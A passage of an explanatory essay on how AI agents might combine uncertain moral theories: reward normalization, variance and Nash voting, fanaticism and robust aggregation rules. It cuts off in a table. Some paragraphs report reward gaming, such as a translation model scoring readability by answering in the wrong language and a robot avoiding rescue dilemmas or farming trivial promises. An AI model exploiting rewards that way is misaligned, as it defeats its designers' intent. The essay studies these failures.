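Scale can also affect how well a network learns each theory, even if the designer adds up the right values. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that in ordinary training, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. If two theories share those layers, multiplying deontology's values by ten would make its updates to them roughly a hundred times as large, and the network would mostly learn features that help predict deontology's values.

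### Asking people for the scale

If the theories don't provide a common scale, it might be possible to get one from people's judgments. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts for choiceworthiness values directly, or asking what an uncertain agent should do in various situations and inferring the scale from the answers.

The trolley formula shows how the second method could work. If someone is indifferent between the two choices with X people on the main track and a credence of p in utilitarianism, then

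k = p(X − 1) / (1 − p)

Suppose she is indifferent at three people when the credence is 0.5. Then k is 2, which predicts that at a credence of 0.3 she will want at least six people on the track before the agent throws the switch. If she is instead indifferent at four, k would have to be about 1.3, and no single scale fits both answers. One merit of the method is that this kind of failure is easy to see. A harder problem is that her answers may also reflect her own credences. A convinced utilitarian may not be able to judge what someone with a credence of 0.3 ought to do.

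Another approach is to find a case where two theories seem to agree and set their units to match there. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can give inconsistent results even for closely related theories. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, and prioritarianism might add up its square root. Suppose the two theories agree about the importance of saving a life. If the life contains 16 units of well-being, prioritarianism counts it as 4, so one prioritarian unit equals 4 utilitarian units. If the life contains 64 units, prioritarianism counts it as 8, so one prioritarian unit equals 8 utilitarian units.

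The same thing happens in Ecoffet and Lehman's double trolley problem, where the agent can push the large man or divert the trolley onto two people. Pushing scores −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology, while diverting scores −2 and −1. If pushing is equally bad under both theories, we should divide deontology's numbers by 4. If diverting is equally bad under both, we should double them.

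### Giving each theory an equal say

Some methods use only the theories' own choiceworthiness values. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare methods that make one statistical property of these values equal for all theories. They judge the methods by a principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

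Lockhart's proposal, the oldest of this kind for moral theories, is to equalize each theory's range, the difference between its best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors object that the range ignores everything in between. In their example, a murderer is at Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all options into permissible and forbidden, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If we equalize the ranges across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Saving a family of four covers only about 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

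They prefer to equalize the *variance*, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. An absolutist theory places most options near either end of its range, so its variance is large for its range, and normalization shrinks its values more.

The first argument for variance is geometrical. With n options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that value every option equally have no influence, and they all lie on one diagonal line, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, which is the square root of their variance. Other measures of distance lead to the range or the average deviation from the median, so the argument supports variance only if there is some reason to prefer straight-line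 distance.

The second argument considers a very small increase in the credence of a theory. Suppose every theory should gain equally from such an increase, where the gain is the expected improvement in the decision on the theory's own normalized scale. Then equalizing variance is the only method that works. If we count only the probability of changing the decision, we should instead equalize the average difference between pairs of options. Equalizing variance is the only method that both arguments support, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think it follows from the more natural version of each. They still call their conclusion tentative, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by another participant in the work, describes the search as a failure in a certain sense.

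One objection to equal say is that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so if it regards most decisions as momentous, we should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this when there is a fact about how the theories compare. When there isn't, they reply that it makes no sense to say one theory has higher stakes than another overall, and that equal say is a way to avoid taking sides. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

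The result also depends on which options we include when normalizing. *Narrow* methods normalize within each decision, and *broad* ones across all the decisions an agent might face. With only two options, a narrow method takes into account only which one each theory prefers, so it becomes a vote weighted by credence. Such a vote can lead an agent to choose in circles, as Ursula did. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to every theory, although whether to lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian.

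Broad methods avoid both faults but require much more information, because you have to know roughly how an option compares with all the others a theory might evaluate. People rarely know this, but a reinforcement learning agent can estimate it from experience.

### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman apply the idea to sequences of decisions. In *variance voting*, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

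Σ C_i [Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)] / √(σ_i² + ε)

Here μ_i(s) is the average of theory i's Q-values over the k actions available in state s, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, that prevents division by zero. The spread is

σ_i² = the average over states s of (1/k) Σ_a [Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)]²

The inner sum weights every available action equally, including those the agent would never take. The outer average covers only the states the agent encounters under its own policy. The Q-values come from Sarsa targets, which avoid the illusion of control.

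If a designer multiplies deontology's rewards by 10, its Q-values and σ grow tenfold, and the factor cancels. Ecoffet and Lehman's agent made the same choices whether or not deontology's rewards were boosted. Because the method normalizes Q-values rather than individual rewards, it also adjusts for how often each theory gives rewards.

Averaging over states lets a theory's stakes vary from step to step. Suppose one theory's Q-values have a standard deviation of 1 at every step. Another theory gives all actions the same Q-value at 99 steps out of 100, and its Q-values have a standard deviation of 10 at the remaining one. Both theories have a σ of 1, but at that remaining step the second theory's vote is ten times as strong as the first's.

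Variance voting removes the arbitrary choice of units, but σ, and therefore the relative weight of the theories, depends on the situations in which the agent is trained. Suppose a simplified trolley problem has one decision per episode, with X drawn evenly from 1 to 10. Utilitarianism's two values differ by X − 1, which gives a σ of about 2.6, and deontology's differ by 1, which gives 0.5. Dividing each theory's values by its σ has the same effect as multiplying deontology's original values by 2.6/0.5, or 5.2, so the agent needs a credence of 0.57 in utilitarianism to save five people on the track. If X ran from 1 to 100 in training, the multiplier would be 57 and the agent would need a credence of 0.93 to save the same five people.

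A theory's variance also depends on how the actions are listed. MacAskill and colleagues give an example of two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. When one option is split into two equivalent ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. MacAskill and colleagues would fix this by giving every option a size and dividing that size when the option is split. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula has no such sizes, so it counts equivalent actions separately. In their gridworld, for example, an agent in a corner has two moves that both leave it where it is.

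Dividing by a small spread also amplifies small errors. A moral theory that is indifferent between all actions should have no effect on the vote. But if its network makes errors of about 0.001, the estimated σ² is about 10⁻⁶ and the formula divides by about 0.0014. The errors then become votes of about 0.7, nearly as strong as a typical vote from a theory with a real preference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a similar result for language models trained with normalized rewards, where a smaller spread of rewards for a prompt makes the update noisier. A larger ε would reduce the problem, but then the units would matter again for any theory whose numbers were small.

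### The doomsday action

Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action to the classic trolley problem in their gridworld. The action is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it is by far the worst option under both theories, and the agent never chooses it. Yet adding it changed the result of variance voting from throwing the switch to doing nothing in many situations.

The reason is that doomsday increases utilitarianism's spread much more than deontology's. After normalization, the difference between one person harmed and five is a smaller part of utilitarianism's total. The simplified version with one decision gives an idea of the size of the effect:

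| Options available | Equivalent multiplier for deontology | Credence needed with five people on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Switch or do nothing | 5.2 | 0.57 |
| Switch, do nothing or doomsday | 31 | 0.89 |
| The same, if utilitarianism gives doomsday −3,000 | 314 | 0.99 |

The worse utilitarianism considers doomsday to be, the less influence it has over the ordinary decision.

One could delete any option that every theory ranks below some other option. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this is fragile, since a third theory that favors doomsday would prevent that option from being deleted, even if the theory had only a tiny credence. They also mention calculating the spread only from actions that the agent's current policy takes. But their policy takes just one action in each state, and a single action has no spread, so this method would need further adjustment.

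They trace the difficulty to Arrow's theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives unless one voter decides everything. The theorem doesn't apply to the credence-weighted sum if the scale is fixed in advance, because adding an option then doesn't change any other option's score. This is a strong reason to prefer a fixed scale, if there is a defensible way to find one.

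### A method that never settles

The spread depends on the states the agent visits, which depend on its policy, which in turn depends on the spread. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, this circular dependence prevents training from converging.

The agent has equal credence in two theories and starts with a choice between two routes. Theory 1 assigns 0 to the first route and 100 to the second, and theory 2 does the reverse, so each theory's values at the start have a variance of 2,500. Each route leads to one more state with two actions, where both theories rank the same action higher but by different amounts. On the first route, the gap between the actions is 4 points on theory 1 and 20 on theory 2. On the second route, these figures are reversed.

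Suppose the agent's policy is to take the first route. Averaging over the two states it visits, theory 1 has a variance of (2,500 + 4)/2 = 1,252 and theory 2 has (2,500 + 100)/2 = 1,300. Theory 1's variance is smaller, so it gets slightly more weight, and the second route scores higher, 0.013 to −0.013. But once the agent takes the second route, the variances swap, theory 2 gets more weight, and the first route scores higher. The agent keeps switching between the routes however long it trains.

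A policy that chose each route half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an untested algorithm that they think would find it. The variances did settle in all their trolley problems. The cycling also matters little in this example, since both routes have a credence-weighted value of 50 on the original numbers. But in a larger problem, a designer couldn't be sure in advance that training would end.

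### Normalizing separate rewards in language models

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as accuracy, readability and length. Adding up these rewards raises the same question of scale as adding up the rewards of moral theories. Researchers have recently tested normalizing each reward separately in systems far larger than a gridworld.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It reinforces the answers whose total is above the group's average, and the training signal is the distance from that average in standard deviations of the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the most variance dominates this signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal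 are about 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method, also called MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward before adding, which makes both correlations about 0.71 and removes the effect of the original units.

They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred its output to the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% under MO-GRPO. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of the outputs under GRPO weren't in Chinese, compared with 6% under MO-GRPO. A large penalty for answering in the wrong language also fixed the problem, so part of the problem was that the readability reward could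 be raised without writing readable text in the right language.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) independently proposed almost the same method, but added a normalization across the whole training batch. In five training runs with a small model that had to use software tools, its method raised average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

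However, Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal influence can be wrong when one objective matters more than another, as safety may matter more than style. The engineers' logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) record four attempts at separate normalization, none of which beat the existing method. The engineers blame the dilution of the reward for correct answers, but the logs are weak evidence because one run crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

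Weights can express priorities, but only if the designer applies them after normalization. If each theory's reward is multiplied by its credence first, the credence cancels:

C_i W_i / (standard deviation of C_i W_i) = W_i / (standard deviation of W_i)

A theory with a credence of 0.001 would then count as much as one with 0.999. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that received a small extra reward for prediction. Normalization scaled this reward up to full size. Varying the reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and training collapsed at every setting.

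Even correctly applied weights may have less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Staying within the limit was much easier than solving the problems. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. A designer who halves the credence in an easily satisfied moral theory may also see little change in behavior.

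Both methods are narrow, meaning that they normalize rewards within the answers to a single prompt, and this is their most serious drawback for moral theories. Suppose the prompt is a trolley problem, and some sampled answers throw the switch while others don't. After each theory's rewards are normalized, the utilitarian scores are exactly the negatives of the deontological ones, whether there are two people on the main track or ten. Training therefore favors whichever theory has more credence, and the number of people has no effect.

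Ichihara and colleagues also tried a broader version, which used a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, estimated from one year's translation data. It also prevented the cheating and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They infer that the rewards need a reasonable scale, not normalization within each group. But the rewards had different statistics in other years' data, and the fixed scale made learning unstable there.

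## What the agent does when theories disagree sharply

Once a designer has settled on a common scale, the credence-weighted reward determines how the agent resolves every conflict between theories. The agent sometimes compromises and sometimes follows a single theory, which may be one it considers almost certainly false.

### The double trolley problem

In Ecoffet and Lehman's double trolley problem, the agent can push the large man in front of the trolley, do nothing and let it hit X people, or compromise by throwing a switch that sends it towards two people. Harm counts the same under each theory as in the classic problem, except that under deontology, pushing the man is much worse than throwing the switch.

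| | Utilitarianism (credence p) | Deontology (credence 1 − p) | Credence-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −4 + 3p |
| Throw the switch | −2 | −1 | −1 − p |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 | −pX |

With more than two people on the main track, throwing the switch is second best under both theories. It scores higher than pushing if p is below 3/4, and higher than doing nothing if p(X − 1) is greater than 1. The agent therefore throws the switch when

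1/(X − 1) < p < 3/4

With five people on the main track, the agent should throw the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. With ten people, the range is 0.11 to 0.75. The upper limit stays the same because the people on the main track are in danger only if the agent does nothing. When X is below 7/3, the agent never throws the switch and goes straight from doing nothing to pushing as p rises. If X varies from 1 to 10 and p from 0 to 1, the agent should throw the switch in 43% of all combinations, do nothing in 34% and push in 23%.

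An agent that follows its most credible theory, draws a theory at random or gives each theory one vote never throws the switch when X is above 2, because neither theory ranks that option first.

The scale still affects which credences lead to the compromise. If we multiply deontology's numbers by ten, the range for five people moves from 0.25–0.75 to 0.77–0.97. However, some range exists whenever X is above 7/3, whatever the multiplier.

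### Compromises that the sum can't reach

Suppose two theories value three options at (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), with theory 1's value first in each pair. If the agent has credence p in theory 1, the options score 10p, 4 and 10(1 − p). For any p, at least one of the extreme options scores 5 or more, so the agent never chooses the middle one. If the middle option were worth (6, 6), the agent would choose it for any p between 0.4 and 0.6.

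A graph shows why. Each option is a point, with theory 1's value on the horizontal axis and theory 2's on the vertical axis. All points with the same credence-weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences. As the score increases, this line moves outwards, and the agent picks the last option it touches. The point (6, 6) lies beyond the line joining the two extremes, so the agent picks it for some credences, but (4, 4) lies inside that line, so the agent never picks it. Changing a theory's unit stretches the graph along one axis, but it can't move a point across the line joining the extremes.

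One can defend the rule here because a fair coin flip between the two extremes has an expected value of 5 under both theories, which is better than 4. If the same choice comes up many times, the agent can alternate between the extremes and average 5 under each theory. But if the choice comes up only once, the outcome is worth 10 under one theory and nothing under the other, and a change in credence from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough to swap the two.

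The problem is familiar from charitable giving. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find it intuitively attractive for donors to split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Maximizing the credence-weighted sum doesn't support it if each dollar is worth the same as the last. For example, if the donor has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories, and each theory assigns the same value to a dollar given to its own charity, the first theory's charity gets everything.

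Maximizing the sum leads to a split if each theory assigns less value to later dollars than to earlier ones. If the values are logarithmic, the donor chooses the fraction x that maximizes 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x). The best x is 0.6, so the money is divided in proportion to credence. This is a reason to divide the money only if the theories actually value it that way.

Alternatively, a designer could change the rule for combining theories. The *Nash product* multiplies the theories' values after raising each one to the power of its weight:

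W₁^p × W₂^(1−p)

Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms, so it favours options that are fairly good according to every theory. It works properly only if all values are at least 1. If the two extreme options are worth (10, 1) and (1, 10), the Nash product picks a compromise worth (4, 4) whenever the first theory's weight p is between about 0.40 and 0.60.

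*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. US adults chose the best compromise among three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one example, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher sum and the second has the higher product. When the two methods disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the outcomes, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%.

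This is good evidence that people don't simply add up benefits when they look for a compromise. It is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty, since the participants were dividing benefits between groups of people, and the word "compromise" in the question may have encouraged them to choose the more equal option. The two methods also agree most of the time. They gave different answers in about 17% of problems with randomly generated outcomes, and in 0.7% of the cases that Moore and colleagues took from Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

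The Nash product has a different problem: its ranking of options depends on each theory's zero point. The units don't matter, because multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor. But if we add 10 to every value in the example above, the extremes become (20, 11) and (11, 20) and the middle becomes (14, 14). With equal credences, each extreme now beats the middle.

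The product of two returns is also harder to use in reinforcement learning, because it isn't a sum of rewards for separate steps. The value of one more point for theory 1 depends on how many points both theories already have, so the agent's state would need to include those totals.

### Domination by a theory with little credence

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small firefighting robot that reaches a hallway with two doors. The robot can see a collapsed person in a burning room through the open door on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are at home. Human firefighters are five minutes away, and the robot has time for only one room.

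Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. The deontological theory requires the robot to save anyone it finds in immediate danger, so it favours the right room.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

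The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in utilitarianism, under which going left is better by 1 point. Going right is better by 9,000 points under deontology, so any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001 would be enough to send the robot right.

Being risk-averse about which theory is true would make this worse. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the left room scores about −200 and the right room about −22, so the robot's preference for the right room becomes twice as strong. An agent would have to be risk-seeking to resist a theory with huge penalties.

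Szabo and colleagues formally define this problem. They call a group of theories *dominant* if the ranking based on all theories is the same as the ranking based on that group alone, and differs from the ranking based on the remaining theories alone. One case of dominance doesn't make a rule fanatical, because if two theories with nearly half the credence each disagree by equal amounts, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie.

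They therefore call a rule *k-fanatical* if, for any set of theories and any actions, it is possible to add new theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the rest. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5 is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager.

They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. The idea of the proof is to construct a theory whose large numbers cancel out its small credence. Suppose the existing theories' weighted scores all lie between −s and s, so that no two actions differ by more than 2s. Put the actions in any order in which the existing favourite doesn't come last. Then add a theory with credence c that gives the i-th action in this order the value

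i × (2s + 1) / c

When the agent multiplies this by c, each action gets 2s + 1 more than the one before it. This gap is larger than any difference between the existing scores, so the total scores rank the actions as the new theory does. The proof works for any c above zero.

This domination depends on the values having no limit. If a designer requires all values to lie between −B and B, a theory with credence c can change the comparison between two actions by at most 2Bc. With B at 100, a theory needs a credence of about 0.5% to reverse a decision that the other theories favour by 1 point. The limit reduces domination, but it also forces designers to understate the stakes under any theory whose values would fall outside that range.

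### Should high stakes decide?

The property that allows domination is often useful. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 in utilitarianism and 0.99 in deontology, and faces a trolley problem with 10,000 people on the main track. Throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −100, so the agent throws it. Many people would approve, even though the choice depends on a theory with only 1% credence.

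This case has almost the same structure as the robot's. In both, the theory with 99% credence favours one action by 1 point, and the theory with 1% credence favours the other by about 9,000 or 10,000 points. A rule that depends only on credences and differences in value has to treat the two cases nearly alike. Someone who wants the agent to throw the switch but wants the robot to go left should therefore doubt the numbers in the robot's case. On the common scale, those numbers make abandoning the person in view as bad under deontology as 9,000 additional deaths are under utilitarianism, which few deontologists would accept.

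But large numbers aren't always mistakes. Szabo and colleagues mention the legal ban on torture, which holds even if torture is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to effects on people in the far future. They assume that all values are already on a common scale, so a designer can't remove the difference in size by normalizing again.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defends the general principle that a tiny chance of something vastly better can outweigh a certainty of something moderately good. One common argument for it proceeds in small steps. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than a certainty of saving one. Each further step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, and each seems like an improvement. After 1,000 steps, the gamble offers about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving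 a number of lives written as 1 followed by 1,000 zeros. Anyone who rejects this gamble has to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the problem also arises outside morality. Anyone who maximizes expected value faces the same problem when a mugger promises astronomical benefits in return for their wallet. They argue that whatever solves the problem for uncertainty about facts will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too.

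Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the solutions carry over. A person with a bounded utility function can avoid the mugger, because no outcome is good enough to justify the risk. But a designer can't assume that all moral theories are bounded. According to total utilitarianism, for example, every additional happy life is worth as much as the last.

The agent could instead bound the values before adding them. Baker tries the function U(x) = 100 tanh(x/100), which leaves small numbers almost unchanged but keeps every value between −100 and 100. This stops a theory with a credence of 0.00001 from deciding a case by assigning an option a value of a million, but it also hides differences in stakes. In one of his examples, theory 1 has a credence of 0.49 and favours an option by 100,000, while theory 2 has a credence of 0.51 and favours the alternative by 10,000.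 After the transformation, both differences are about 100, so the agent follows theory 2.

In the firefighting case, the same function almost eliminates deontology's influence. It turns both −1,000 and −10,000 into roughly −100, so the two rooms score almost the same under deontology. The robot now goes left, and would do so even if its credence in deontology were 99.9%.

Baker adds that an agent should be unsure whether to bound the values. If it tries to settle this by comparing stakes, the unbounded rule will usually seem to have more at stake, and the agent may still end up following the fanatical theory.

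Uncertainty about the scale can have the same effect as uncertainty about the theories. Baker describes *amplifications*, versions of a theory with the same verdicts but higher stakes. Because the verdicts are the same, thinking about particular cases can't show which version is true. Suppose a designer divides her credence in deontology equally between a version that gives −1 to throwing the switch and one that gives −1,000. The agent then acts as if the penalty were 500.5. When the designer averages over possible scales, the largest one she takes seriously therefore has the most influence.

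### Replacing the mean

Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted mean, and means are sensitive to extreme values. Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives from statistics.

The first is a *trimmed mean*. For each action, the agent sorts the theories by the value they give it. It drops theories with a total credence of at most k from the bottom of the list, does the same at the top, and averages the rest. The remaining credences should be rescaled to sum to 1. The printed definition omits this step, but the worked example gives the rescaled result. With k at 0.1, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that theories can systematically dominate this rule if their total credence is above k, but not otherwise.

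The second is the *weighted median*, the value with at most half the credence on theories that rate the action higher and at most half on theories that rate it lower. It isn't fanatical for any k below 0.5.

Both methods provide this protection by making the agent somewhat less sensitive to stakes. If a theory has more than half the credence, the median is always that theory's value. In the classic trolley problem, an agent with a credence of 0.49 in utilitarianism would never throw the switch, however many people were on the main track. With a trimmed mean, the agent's choice can change suddenly at the cut-off. With k at 0.1 and a million people on the track, the agent does nothing if its credence in utilitarianism is 0.10 and throws the switch if it is 0.11. Szabo and colleagues suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise, but they do not specify the amount.

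Another option is *maximin*, which picks the action whose lowest value under any theory is highest. This rule is Pascalian too, because it ignores credences, so the most pessimistic theory can determine the choice however low its credence.

Using the median causes another problem in reinforcement learning, because the sum of the median rewards at each step can differ from the median of the theories' total returns. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and a plan has three steps. Each step gets −10 from a different theory and 0 from the other two. The median reward is 0 at every step, so an agent trained on median rewards would estimate the plan's return as 0, although it is −10 under every theory. The agent would choose this plan over a single action that gets −1 from all three theories.

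To avoid this, the designer would have to estimate each theory's return separately and take the median. But then the agent no longer maximizes the sum of a single reward, and the standard guarantees for Q-learning don't apply. The credence-weighted mean has neither problem, because adding over theories and then over time gives the same result as adding in the opposite order.

### How domination spreads in a sequential task

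A philosopher's example starts with the agent already facing a choice on which moral theories disagree. A reinforcement learning agent also learns whether to enter such situations, so a theory that dominates one decision can influence many earlier ones.

The robot's deontological theory requires it to save people it *encounters*. Suppose the theory assigns 0 if the robot waits outside and never finds anyone. Under utilitarianism, waiting outside is worth −3, since one person will die in the right room and an expected two in the left. With a credence of 0.01 in deontology, waiting outside scores 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97, while the best option inside scores −11.98. The robot therefore stays outside and lets everyone die, which is the worst result under utilitarianism, the theory it is 99% sure of.

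This can even affect situations in which the theories agree. Suppose that a fraction q of buildings contain a hallway like this one. In the rest, the robot can save one person without any conflict between the theories. Saving that person scores 0 under both theories, and staying outside scores −1 under utilitarianism. If the robot can't tell the buildings apart in advance, entering scores −11.98q and staying outside scores −0.99(1 − q) − 2.97q. Staying outside is better when q is above 0.099. If one building in ten has such a hallway, the robot won't enter any building, although in most it could save someone and satisfy both theories.

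A deontologist would probably object that refusing to look for victims evades the duty to save them. If so, the reward function is missing a duty to look. Mistakes of this kind matter most in the theory with the largest numbers, because the agent gains most by exploiting them. The agent can also exploit large rewards. If a theory with 1% credence gives +1,000 for every promise kept, each one is worth 10 points, and the agent has a reason to make and keep as many trivial promises as it can.

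Discounting reduces this influence only slowly. The robot's two choices in the hallway differ by 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 points under deontology. With γ at 0.99, the robot would give up a full utilitarian point to avoid a loss of this size almost 450 steps later.

To find out whether one theory dominates, a designer should look at which situations the agent avoids or seeks out, as well as what it does in dilemmas. The agent may avoid some dilemmas altogether, for example by never entering a burning building.

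### Nash voting

The methods discussed so far combine the theories' numbers. In *Nash voting*, Ecoffet and Lehman instead train a separate learner for each theory and let these learners compete for control of the agent. (It isn't the Nash product. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only its own strategy.)

Each learner begins the episode with the same voting budget. At every step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. Each vote uses up part of the learner's budget, and in the main experiments this amount is the vote's absolute size. If a learner's votes would exceed its remaining budget, they are scaled down to fit, and the learner has no budget left for the rest of the episode.

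Multiplying a theory's rewards by 1,000 doesn't increase its budget, so this method gives no advantage to theories with larger rewards. A learner for a theory with little credence can still win a decision by saving its points. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and each learner has 100 points. If a learner for a theory with 99% credence spends one point on every decision, its weighted vote is 0.99 each time. A learner for a theory with 1% credence can save all 100 points for the decision that matters most to it and win by 1.00 to 0.99. The first learner may anticipate this and spend more on that decision, so the two have to learn their strategies against each other.

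The method worked less well in the experiments. In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, no matter how many people were on the main track. Each episode had only one important decision, so neither learner had a reason to save its votes, and both used their whole budgets.

Nash voting also failed to find the compromise in the double trolley problem. The agent pushed the man if utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing if deontology did. Apart from minor artefacts, it never threw the switch. To see why, suppose each learner has a voting budget of 1 and utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6. If the utilitarian learner puts its whole budget into voting for pushing, pushing gets 0.6 points. The deontological learner has 0.4 weighted points to divide between voting for the switch and voting against pushing. However it divides them, pushing stays 0.2 points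 ahead of the switch, so the learner with less credence can't obtain even its second choice.

Here is how the rules compare:

| Rule | Double trolley, five people on the main track, 40% utilitarianism | Firefighting robot, 1% deontology | Classic trolley, 10,000 people, 1% utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted reward | Throw the switch | Right room | Throw the switch |
| Mean with 10% trimmed | Throw the switch | Left room | Do nothing |
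| Weighted median | Do nothing | Left room | Do nothing |
| Nash voting, one decision | Do nothing | Left room | Do nothing |

Ecoffet and Lehman didn't train agents on the robot's problem or with 10,000 people, so the Nash voting entries for those cases are based on the reasoning above.

Both faults became less severe when the training set-up changed. In one variant, each episode contained two classic trolley problems, and the learners had a single budget of votes for both. During the first problem, the learners didn't know how many people would be on the track in the second. When little was at stake in the first, they saved votes for the second, so the number of people now had some effect on the outcome.

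In another variant of the double trolley problem, the learners were trained without information about their opponent's theory. During training, each learner was randomly assigned utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that rated throwing the switch at −4 and pushing at −1. Ecoffet and Lehman added this third theory only to make the opponent unpredictable. When they tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally threw the switch. This suggests that the original failure came partly from training each learner to outvote a specific opponent. Variance voting found the compromise without any change to the training.

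The evidence for these improvements is fairly weak. Training was unstable in both variants, so Ecoffet and Lehman published maps they picked as representative. When they combined two double trolley problems in one episode, training was so unstable that they couldn't tell whether an equilibrium existed.

They also tried making the cost of a vote equal to the square of its size, which voting theorists often consider better. The agent then did throw the switch near the boundary between pushing and doing nothing. But it also told the pointless lie in the guard trolley problem, so they attribute the apparent compromise to unstable training.

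If theories come in several versions, the designer has to multiply each theory's votes, rather than its budget, by its credence. Otherwise, splitting a theory into versions can change the outcome. Suppose casting v votes uses up v² of a theory's budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can cast at most √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then divides deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and deontology wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the case.

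Adding the doomsday action didn't change Nash voting's decisions, which is a clear advantage over variance voting. But Nash voting may have its own version of the problem of domination spreading through a task. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a learner could steer the agent into situations where an opposing theory has a lot at stake, so that the opponent uses up its budget. They didn't test for this. Such tactics can't work with the credence-weighted reward, because a single learner maximizes the total and there are no budgets to exhaust.

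## Theories that give no cardinal values

The calculations so far have relied on numbers such as −5 for five people harmed. Many moral theories don't supply such numbers, for several different reasons:

- A merely ordinal theory only ranks the options.
- An absolute theory forbids certain acts, whatever the alternatives are.
- A theory with lexical priorities puts one consideration above another, so that no gain in the lower one makes up for any loss in the higher one.
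- An incomplete theory is silent about some options or situations.

Ecoffet and Lehman worked only with cardinal theories for simplicity. They acknowledge that Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, seems to fit a ranking better than a set of numbers. They also report MacAskill's view that many seemingly ordinal theories are really lexical.

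### Rankings

Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and must choose between three options. The first theory is cardinal and gives A, B and C the values 0, 2 and 3.5. The second only ranks them, with A above B and B above C. To add the theories up, the designer has to pick numbers for the ranking:

| Numbers chosen for A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
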